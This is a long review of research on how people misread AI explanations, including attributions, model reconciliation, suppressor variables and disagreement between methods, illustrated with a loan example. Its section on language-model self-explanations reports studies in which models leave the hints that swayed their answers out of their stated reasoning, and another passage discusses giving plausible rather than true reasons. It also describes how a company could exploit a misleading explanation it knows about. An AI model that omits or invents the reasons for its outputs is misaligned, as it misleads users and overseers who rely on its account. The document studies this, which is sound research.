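For ICE curves within scope, the paper reports only the Navigator's gain over the explanation alone, which was 13.4 percentage points. Two of the overall figures for attributions do not match the averages of their parts. Four questions at 67.6 per cent and six at 28.7 average 44.3 per cent, not the reported 49.3, and the same calculation for the full Navigator gives 71.6, not 76.0. The three conditions rank in the same order with the reported or the recalculated figures.

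The results without a chatbot show that pressure to answer in the interviews was not the whole problem. Even when "cannot tell" was offered as an answer, people chose it for fewer than three in ten of the questions that attributions could not answer, and for about one in six of those that ICE curves could not answer.

Stating the scope helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped significantly more, by 16 points for attributions and 26 for curves. People who used the full Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. Both chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so extra practice may account for part of their gains. The two chatbot groups took almost equally long, so practice cannot explain much of the difference between them.

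The test somewhat favoured the Navigator, because the system's built-in descriptions included the misreadings from the interviews and the test covered the same kinds of information. The study does not show whether the Navigator would catch a misreading its designers had not foreseen, or whether people would remember the lesson a month later. No group used a chatbot that offered a second explanation without stating the scope of the first, and only the nine interviews suggest that such a chatbot would not have been enough. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

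The problem seems to be very common. In the chat logs, about 77.5 per cent of participants' questions were outside the scope of the explanation they were looking at. This figure is rough because a language model sorted the questions and participants had to ask a minimum number.

An organisation that is honest about the scope of its explanations may get lower ratings for them. People whose chatbot only stated the limits of the attributions rated them as less detailed than people with no chatbot did. The full Navigator removed this difference. None of the conditions significantly changed how easy people thought the explanations were to understand, although their actual understanding differed greatly.

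### Feeling that one understands

People tend to feel that they understand things far more deeply than they do. Rozenblit and Keil described this tendency, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in 2002, and Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to explainable AI in 2021. According to Xuan and colleagues, the 2021 study found that people who had seen attributions for individual decisions drew conclusions about how the model behaved in general. Chromik and colleagues argued that simplified explanations lead people to overestimate what they know about a model.

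*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) extended this finding to other types of explanation. The researchers showed 200 people four types of explanation for a model that diagnosed disease. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. The researchers used only models simple enough to read directly, so no mistake could be due to an unfaithful explanation.

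People did best with a chart of how two inputs affected the diagnosis, with 85 per cent judging the settled statement correctly. This fell to 68 per cent with a ranking of the inputs by overall importance, 53 per cent with counterfactuals, and 50 per cent with a display of the complete model. Anyone can inspect an interpretable model, but an untrained person may not be able to read it.

People most readily over-interpreted the explanations they understood best. Counterfactuals were less misleading, but even with these, only 39 per cent of people recognised that the open statement was open. People who missed this tended to be more confident than those who recognised it, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four types of explanation. Asking people whether they understand an explanation, or how sure they are, is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have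 misread it.

Chromik and colleagues identified a mistaken generalisation. The 2025 study measured similar mistakes across several types of explanation and also found overconfidence. The 2026 interviews traced the assumptions behind these mistakes, and the experiment that followed tested a way to correct them.

### Experts misread explanations too

Professionals who build models may also make these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Each participant received a tutorial on the tool.

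The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted errors in its data. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. The tools accurately showed the jump, but only four of the 11 data scientists questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

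Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in a chart of an individual decision represented, and more than half did not understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The researchers showed some participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it.

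The survey partly supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, since people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. But the choice of tool did not prevent the other problems. Several of the 11 data scientists trusted their tool because it was public and widely used, even when they did not fully understand it.

The study is several years old and covers two tools as they were then. More recent work suggests that people with technical training may misread explanations in their own ways. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. Participants imagined themselves stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in English, another only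 announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, a robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. They can show which move the robot rated highest, but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

Overall, AI students and people without AI training both preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The students had about 2.15 times the other group's odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank, and the other group had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that announced its moves. The students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but judged it more intelligent.

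The written comments show that both groups trusted the numbers more than they had reason to. Many students assumed that a sound algorithm produced the numbers and that they could use them to find faults later, even if they could not interpret them now. Some people without training decided instead that anything so hard to understand must come from a superior intelligence. They also valued the plain announcements, which reassured them that the robot was doing what it said.

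This experiment measured impressions, not whether people interpreted an explanation correctly or acted on it, so the effect of explanations on reliance needs separate evidence. The two groups were similar in age and education, but one was students and the other online workers, so they may differ in more than AI training. The results still count against the idea that technical knowledge reliably makes people cautious.

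The researchers had included the numbers as a point of comparison, not to impress anyone. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses the case to define an explainability pitfall as a harmful effect of an explanation that nobody intended, such as misplaced trust. A dark pattern, by contrast, is a design that deliberately tricks people. Intention matters for deciding whom to blame, but the recipient can be harmed either way, and a company that knows of a pitfall can exploit it. For example, a lender that wanted fewer complaints could add impressive but accurate figures to its refusal letters.

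### Whether training would be enough

One response is that people need lessons in reading explanations, as they do with maps or medical test results. The evidence partly supports this. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the flawed model. The Navigator experiment is stronger evidence. A few minutes of correction taught participants a good deal about which conclusions one type of explanation could not support. They took the test on new applicants and without the chatbot, so they must have learned something they could apply to other cases.

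General training has a weaker record. The data scientists had tutorials that explained the scores, but most still could not describe them. In the 2025 study, Xuan and colleagues found that knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect on whether people recognised what an explanation left open. Education had a small but significant effect, with each further level adding about a sixth of a mark out of four. The machine learning result is limited evidence against training, because only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge. The AI students are a more worrying example, since some cited their coursework as a reason to think they could use the numbers.

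Training is also more practical for some recipients than for others. A caseworker who reads attributions every day could learn to ask what they leave out, and her employer could test her on it. An applicant may receive one such explanation in ten years. It is unreasonable to expect her to take a course first, and the bank is much better placed to prevent the mistake. Ehsan and Riedl recommend training both designers and users, but only alongside more research with users and designs that make people stop and think. They doubt that anyone can eliminate pitfalls completely.

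Training also cannot supply information that an explanation lacks. Suppose the man with five accounts has learned exactly how attributions work. He now knows that he cannot tell from the −4 whether to open another account or close one, so he will not repeat the mistake that lost him five points. But he still needs the bank to show him the curve before he can work out what to do.

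## When an explanation conflicts with what people already believe

Unlike the man with five accounts, a customer might read his explanation correctly and still reject it because it contradicts what he believes about banks or himself.

Sometimes only the output surprises people. The loan applicant may have expected approval, yet find it natural that a bank counts a missed payment against her. Sometimes only the reasons are surprising, as when a clerk at the bank expects the refusal because of the missed payment, then sees that the applicant's short time in her job has a larger attribution. Both can surprise a customer who regards his six accounts as proof of good standing. He expects approval, then learns that the accounts lowered his score by nine points.

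### What people want when the output surprises them

The idea that a surprising result needs a different explanation is old. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, an early paper that went online in 2013, describes a procedure in which a program that reasons with probabilities works out what the reader probably expects, for instance that more support for a conclusion will raise the program's belief in it. If the result matches, the program gives a basic explanation, and if not, it explains what caused the mismatch. The paper warns that people may refuse to accept a system's findings if it ignores their expectations.

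Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *That's (not) the output I expected!*, tested a version of this idea by showing 181 people the outputs of a system that sorts texts into categories, each with an explanation. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the category the system chose, while counterfactual explanations, as they use the term, gave the reasons it chose that category instead of another. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones unexpected outputs, since surprised people usually have an alternative in mind.

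The prediction about expected outputs was correct, but neither kind of explanation suited unexpected outputs. This counts against the view that contrast is what people are missing, but does not refute it, because the counterfactual explanations seemed to contain some of what people needed. Apparently, knowing which output someone expected is not enough to explain why they did not get it.

In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would like. According to Riveiro's (2024) slides on both projects, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, 162 people chose from a list and 55 others answered in their own words. The list offered a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a hybrid of the two, other information, or no explanation.

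When a system's output matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it did not match, people who chose from a list of explanations disagreed about which they wanted. Those who wrote freely slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the output. The list did not include a mechanistic option, which may be why the two groups differed. People who see a system make what looks like a mistake may want to know whether it is broken, and they cannot learn that from the reasons for one output.

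These studies measured what people liked or asked for, which may not be what would help them. They also varied only whether the output was expected, so they cannot show how people react to surprising reasons. The setting was also artificial, which is a common weakness in the field. In *Explainable AI*, a later set of slides, Riveiro summarises a review of 95 studies that found a lack of realistic experiments and no common theory. Professionals may also want different explanations than the public does. Bove and colleagues cite interviews in which many doctors preferred alternative hypotheses to the attributions their system offered.

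### Explanation as model reconciliation

If people are surprised because they hold a false belief about the system, an explanation could correct that belief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm for robots and other systems that plan their actions. They criticise earlier systems for delivering a "soliloquy", which justifies a plan using the system's own model of the task without accounting for the listener's different model.

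One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A single tuck action does both. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts the block down. The tuck seems pointless to a person who doesn't know about the balance problem and expects only the other three actions.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare plans by their cost, which here is the number of actions. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan that works according to M. The method then runs as follows:

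1. The robot finds the best plan π in its own model R, so that C(π, R) = C*(R). For Fetch, both are 4.
2. It checks the plan against H, its estimate of the person's model. If C(π, H) is greater than C*(H), the plan will look wrong to the person. Here the plan costs 4 and the person expects 3.
3. It lists every difference between R and H. The person does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso.
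4. It searches for the smallest set of corrections that turns H into a model H′ in which C(π, H′) = C*(H′).
5. It communicates only those corrections.

For Fetch, it is enough to add one fact to the person's model, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. The three-action plan then no longer works in that model, so the robot's plan becomes the best one available.

A short explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Suppose somebody later mentions that the robot, Fetch, must also lower its torso. The person still doesn't know that tucking the robot's arm does this, so the plan now seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the robot's model and the person's could undo it. Adding that tucking lowers the torso would make this explanation monotonic, but longer. An explanation that covers every difference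 can't be undone this way, but it is often far too much to take in.

The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes such explanations as social, contrastive and selective, the qualities Miller found in everyday explanation. They are also faithful to the system's model, because the algorithm may only make corrections that are true of that model, so the robot cannot invent a reason the person would find easier to accept.

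### What reconciliation can leave wrong

The same approach applies to the loan refusal. Suppose the applicant thinks the bank approves anyone with 35 points and ignores missed payments. She therefore counts 30 + 8 = 38 points and expects approval. The bank could correct either belief, or both.

| What the bank tells her | Her score as she sees it | Threshold as she sees it | Points she thinks she lacks |
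|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 35 | None |
| The threshold is 40 | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| A missed payment costs 10 points | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| Both | 28 | 40 | 12 |

Either correction alone makes the refusal understandable, so there is more than one smallest explanation. The 2020 survey cites evidence that people value such equivalent corrections differently. Here the corrections also have different consequences. If the bank mentions only the threshold, the refusal will no longer surprise her, but she will wrongly think that another €200 a month would be enough. If she gets the raise and applies again, she will still be 10 points short.

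The method depends even more on the estimate of what she believes. Suppose she knows the threshold and the penalty but assumes that the bank counts her household's income of €5,000 a month, so she expects a score of 50 + 8 − 10 = 48. The bank guesses that she doesn't know the threshold and writes to tell her that it is 40. She learns nothing from the letter, so she still thinks the refusal is a mistake and may even conclude that the bank added up her score incorrectly.

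Chakraborti and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the robot already has the person's model. They acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it, and that the learned model might be less detailed than the system's own or take a different form. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who cannot work out the best plan from the corrected model will not see why the correction matters. A 2018 study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, adds that even with a model of the user, it is still hard to account for the user's cognitive abilities and unstated preferences.

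The algorithm also corrects only the person, never the robot. If Fetch could move safely with its arm out, it would teach the robot's mistake to a person who had been right. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that people could dispute an explanation and so update the robot's model, but their method doesn't include this. A bank that wants to learn from its customers would need to let them dispute its explanations, since an applicant who finds a refusal absurd is sometimes right.

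### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

An easier way to avoid conflict is to give people a reason they will accept, whether or not it is the real one. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, defend this for some uses. They think that when a service robot does something surprising, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it plausibly fits the robot's behaviour. They insist on the true reason for investigations and legal compliance.

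The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to maintain. Sheh and Monteath themselves note that users may be unable to tell a true explanation from one that merely fits the system's behaviour. An explanation's use can also change after it is given. For example, a bank may write a refusal letter to keep a customer content, but the letter becomes evidence if she appeals.

A system can also be designed to give explanations that are both plausible and faithful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. They trained it to detect features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. If it finds at least two melanoma features, it diagnoses melanoma, lists the features and marks where they are.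 The listed features therefore determine the diagnosis, although people cannot interpret the neural network that detects them.

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The diagnosis raised their average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25 per cent and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 17.52 per cent. Since the explanations always came last, growing familiarity with the system may account for some of these increases.

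In the phase without AI, the clinicians had given their own reasons by choosing features from the same list. This let the researchers measure the overlap between a clinician's reasons and the system's. They doubled the number of shared features and divided it by the number the clinician named plus the number the system named. If a clinician named two features and the system named the same two plus another, the overlap would be 4/5, or 0.8.

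Trust rose only slightly with overlap. When clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation was 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both diagnosed a mole. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the correlation for moles was negative because the system often gave an odd explanation, "melanoma simulator", that many clinicians did not accept.

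Agreement with the system's diagnosis mattered far more than agreement with its reasons. On a ten-point scale, clinicians rated their trust in the system at an average of 7.55 when they shared its diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. These averages combine the phases with and without explanations. They do not prove that disagreement lowered trust, but they suggest that a surprising diagnosis troubles doctors much more than an unfamiliar reason for an expected one.

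The clinicians also did not share a single set of professional beliefs that the explanations could match, so an explanation that seems obvious to one dermatologist may surprise another. The average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same image was 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the system.

In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tracked the eye movements of dermatologists using an improved version of the system. Accuracy improved more than in the earlier study. Explanations raised it from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent across the 76 participants, although 20 of them did worse. When dermatologists disagreed with the system, their eyes stopped at more points, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

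### How a faithful explanation can look wrong

Some faithful explanations look wrong even to experts, because a model can use an input unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a blood test for a disease reads higher at certain times of day. Patient A's reading of 5 consists of a disease signal of 2 and a time-of-day effect of 3. A good model uses the time of day to subtract the 3. The table compares A with two patients tested at an hour with no effect. The baseline is a healthy person tested at that hour, with a reading of 0.

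| Patient | Reading | Time-of-day effect | Attribution: reading | Attribution: time of day | Disease score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 5 |

The model is right to correct for the time of A's blood test. A and B have the same disease signal and get the same score. Without the correction, A would score as high as C, whose signal is more than twice as strong. But A's doctor sees that the model counted the time of day as evidence against disease. She knows that the hour of a blood test has no bearing on whether someone is ill, so she concludes that the model has learned nonsense.

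Time of day is a suppressor variable here, which means it is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

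A suppressor can receive more weight than the informative input. In one example, one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only noise. The two noises have a correlation of c and typical sizes of s₁ and s₂. In the best linear model, the weight of the noise-only measurement is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative one. If the correlation is 0.8 and the first noise is twice the size of the second, this factor is −1.6. A method that ranks inputs by the size of their weights would rank the noise-only measurement first.

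Haufe and colleagues list widely used methods that can give importance to suppressors, including SHAP and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual for patient A might state that the same reading at another hour would have produced a score of 5. This is true of the model but misleading about the patient, whose reading at that hour would have been 2. Interpretable models have the same problem, because people can read the formula "score = reading − time-of-day effect" and still misunderstand the minus sign.

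The doctor wanted to know what time of day has to do with the disease, and common tests of faithfulness will not show that. Many of them remove an input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing time of day does make them worse, so the explanation passes, as it should if the question is what the model uses.

She cannot trust every strange attribution, though. Suppose a hospital had tested its sickest patients in the morning, and the model had learned to treat later tests as a sign of health. The attribution for a late test would again be negative, but this time it would reflect a quirk of the hospital's schedule that might not hold elsewhere. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explanation methods do not separate suppressors from confounders, which are outside factors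 that influence both an input and the outcome. Someone has to know how the data arose to tell them apart.

If the developers know, they can explain in one sentence that everyone's readings run 3 points higher at that hour, so the model subtracts 3. This is a small example of model reconciliation because it corrects the doctor's assumption that every input with an attribution is evidence for or against disease.

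### When a language model explains itself

Language models produce especially plausible explanations, and researchers can check whether these explanations omit what drove the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one approach. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains its verdict by citing the generosity of the act. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. To be faithful, the model's new explanation should mention the secrecy if the verdict changes and leave it out otherwise.

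Other tests insert a hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In a loan file, the hint might be a note that the branch manager is against the loan.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged its influence 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints about which answer the user favoured. An earlier evaluation that Young cites found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

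A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, which are what people usually read. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and then leave it out. Final answers may also omit it because they are shorter, but either way the reader doesn't learn about it.

Such omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes had systematic biases that their written reasoning did not mention. Reasoning models did better than others but still left some biases unmentioned.

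The exact rates deserve some caution. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching for mentions of it can mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may give different answers to the same question. A change of answer is therefore not always due to the change in the question.

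Two of the earlier studies give a less bleak picture. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations improve predictions of a model's behaviour on average, and they also examined why some were badly misleading. When models judged whether someone had a high income, a badly misleading explanation was about 40 per cent more likely if the two cases differed in education and 25 per cent more likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words, and were not hiding social bias. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that the larger models, whose explanations were more faithful, also came closer to the reasons people gave. Plausibility is therefore no reason to distrust an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation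 is true either.

### Whether explanations should fit people's beliefs

The strongest reason to fit an explanation to a user's beliefs is that the explainer knows the user has a false belief about the system. The person watching Fetch needs one fact, which would be hard to find in a full description of the robot. Familiar terms also help, at least for people who know them. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of skin imaging gained more from explanations, while those who rarely used such imaging did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone.

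People can also read their own beliefs into an explanation. Chanda and colleagues describe a dermatologist whose system highlights the lower left of a lesion. She finds a feature there that she knows is a sign of melanoma, and assumes the system used it. But the system may have responded to something else in the same place, such as a ruler or a surgeon's mark. Their own system reduces this risk by naming the feature as well as its location. They acknowledge that a model trained to reason like dermatologists may miss patterns that dermatologists have never noticed.

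Asking experts whether an explanation looks right cannot settle whether it is right. Haufe and colleagues note that experts may reject a correct explanation because it relies on a pattern they do not know, or accept an incorrect one because it seems familiar. They also warn of a circle in which people adjust their beliefs to fit a misleading explanation. For example, a doctor who sees time of day in every attribution may eventually decide that it is related to the disease, and then find the next explanation convincing.

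The explainer should use people's beliefs to decide where to begin and which facts to include, but not to decide what the reasons for the decision were. If the real reason is surprising, the explainer should say so and give the background needed to understand it. If nobody can supply that background, the conflict is a reason to investigate the model.

Explaining a system's output only when it surprises people would save them time, and the 2022 study by Riveiro and Thill suggests that most would be happy with that. But it would also hide some of the most useful conflicts between explanations and beliefs. For instance, a doctor who got the cancer diagnosis she expected would not learn that the model had relied on the hospital's name on the scan and could fail on scans from other hospitals.

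## Why the same decision gets different explanations in different contexts

An organisation can give two different explanations of the same decision, and both can be correct. The explanation depends on what the recipient wants to do with it, the baseline used for comparison, and the method that generates it. It also depends on the social setting and on which model the organisation chose from several that predict equally well.

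### What the recipient will use it for

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the qualities of a good explanation vary with its usage context (who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting). They collected 12 qualities from earlier research and asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with financial investments to rate how important each would be for tasks such as auditing a model. The table gives the two groups' combined average ratings for four of the qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

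| Quality of the explanation | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

The experts rated these tasks for one of five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. The task affected their ratings significantly but the application did not. An auditor of loan decisions may therefore want much the same from an explanation as an auditor of diagnoses, while a loan officer may want something different.

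Liao and colleagues conclude that people will sacrifice some faithfulness in certain contexts, but their figures support this only weakly, since ratings for faithfulness never fall below 4.10. Ratings for completeness vary much more, by almost a full point between auditing and making a decision. Context seems to affect how complete people want an explanation to be more than how faithful. The survey ratings also came from small groups imagining the tasks, and the qualities people rate highly may not be the ones that help them most.

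Even a designer who knew these preferences would struggle to prepare one explanation for everybody. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compare the problem to surveillance cameras outside a bank. The cameras record hundreds of hours of video, but an investigator needs only three seconds of it. Which three seconds she needs depends on whether she is looking for a robber, an accomplice or a witness, and she may not know that until the case develops. Similarly, a short explanation of a complex system will omit information some recipients need, and a complete one will make that information hard to find.

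Researchers often ignore context when they test explanations. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) suggest this is a main reason studies of explainable AI contradict one another.

### One refusal, three baselines

The loan applicant's attributions depend on which group the bank compares her to. Each attribution is still the input's weight × (her value − the baseline value), and only the baseline changes. The table compares her €3,000 a month, two years in the job and one missed payment with the averages for all applicants, first-time applicants and approved applicants, which are shown in brackets.

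| Input | All applicants | First-time applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (hundreds of euros) | −5 (35) | +6 (24) | −15 (45) |
| Years in current job | −8 (4) | +4 (1) | −16 (6) |
| Missed payments | −5 (0.5) | −8 (0.2) | −9 (0.1) |
| Total | −18 | +2 | −40 |
| Baseline score | 46 | 26 | 68 |

The model, the person and the decision are the same in every column, but the explanation changes with the comparison group. When she is compared with first-time applicants, her income and time in the job count in her favour, and the missed payment is the only reason against her. When she is compared with approved applicants, her time in the job and income matter most.

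Her total is +2 even though the bank refused her, because she scored two points more than the average first-time applicant, whom the bank would also refuse. The total has little to do with the 12 points by which she fell short.

*Do not explain without context* (2021) uses SHAP on real credit data to compare one borrower with all applicants, with those who defaulted, and with those who repaid. The importance of the inputs changed with the comparison group. The comparisons with all applicants and with those who repaid gave similar results, because the data contained many more customers who repaid than who defaulted.

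No baseline is neutral. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case whose output equals the average that SHAP normally uses. The bank's average applicant, for instance, has missed half a payment, which no real applicant can do. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the choice of zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attributions. If the baseline is zero for every input, the applicant's attributions are +30, +8 and −10, and her short time in the job becomes an advantage.

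The baseline should therefore depend on the comparison the person has in mind. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that recipients should choose the baseline deliberately. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) warns that someone who wants to reverse a refusal can be misled when an input appears to have helped her. When the applicant is compared with first-time applicants, her income appears to have helped, yet a higher income would have got her the loan.

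The explanation also depends on which output the bank explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports that the most important input, and even the signs of the inputs' contributions, can differ between a model's estimated probability and the yes-or-no decision based on it. Suppose the bank explains its decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and its baseline is a single customer with the average figures of approved applicants. SHAP replaces that customer's figures with the applicant's, one at a time. Whatever the order, the decision changes to refusal only after both income and tenure have been replaced, when the score has dropped from 68 to below 40. Each of these inputs therefore gets −0.5. The missed payment gets 0, although it lowered the score by nine points.

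### When explanation methods disagree

Bove and colleagues pointed out that two faithful methods can disagree because they define importance differently. The table shows the results of three methods on the original loan formula. The gradient is the change in score for one more unit of an input. Gradient × input multiplies that change by the applicant's value for that input.

| Method | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Largest |
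|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | +4 | −10 | Missed payments |
| Gradient × input | +30 | +8 | −10 | Income |
| SHAP (average applicant) | −5 | −8 | −5 | Years in job |

Every number is exact, but each method ranks a different input first. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of an input, gradient × input measures the total points the input contributed, and SHAP measures its contribution relative to the average applicant. The gradient also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands of euros, income would have the largest gradient, at 100.

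For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they checked whether the methods agreed on the most important inputs, the order of those inputs, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

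Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole regions but 0.001 between two that scored individual pixels, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation.

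In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They often preferred a method because of the theory behind it, because it was recent, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, 12 (the 86 per cent reported in the paper) used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

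The experiment does not show how often the methods are wrong because, according to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), there is generally no single "true internal reason" for a model's decision to check them against. But the data scientists wanted to know which inputs mattered most, and they got several answers with no indication that "most" had several meanings.

Explanations can also vary for no good reason. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations stay the same under small changes that should not matter, such as slight noise in the data or an input that repeats another. Explanations from popular methods, including SHAP, often changed. Suppose the bank's file lists the applicant's income both per month and per year, and the formula splits the weight for income equally between the two entries. Everyone's score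 stays the same, but her attribution of −5 for income becomes two of −2.5. Income had tied with missed payments, and now each income entry ranks below missed payments.

Sengupta and colleagues score reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. The score can show that a method is unstable, but not that it is correct, since a method that gave everyone the same explanation would score a perfect 1. A similar doubt applies to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be unsuited to what the applicant wants to know.

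### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

Using one respected method consistently would not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

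Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. She will correctly identify some proportion of the increases and some proportion of the decreases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee that these two proportions add up to more than 1, the total expected from tossing a coin.

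The proof relies on the baseline, which makes an attribution depend partly on how the model treats cases far from the applicant. For any behaviour near her and any attribution, one can therefore construct a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour far from her. Income can then have the same attribution in a model where more income helps her and in one where it hurts her.

The loan formula is exempt because it is linear. Anyone who knows the baseline can divide income's attribution of −5 by income's gap from it, also −5, and recover the weight of 1. But in one simple family of curved models, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

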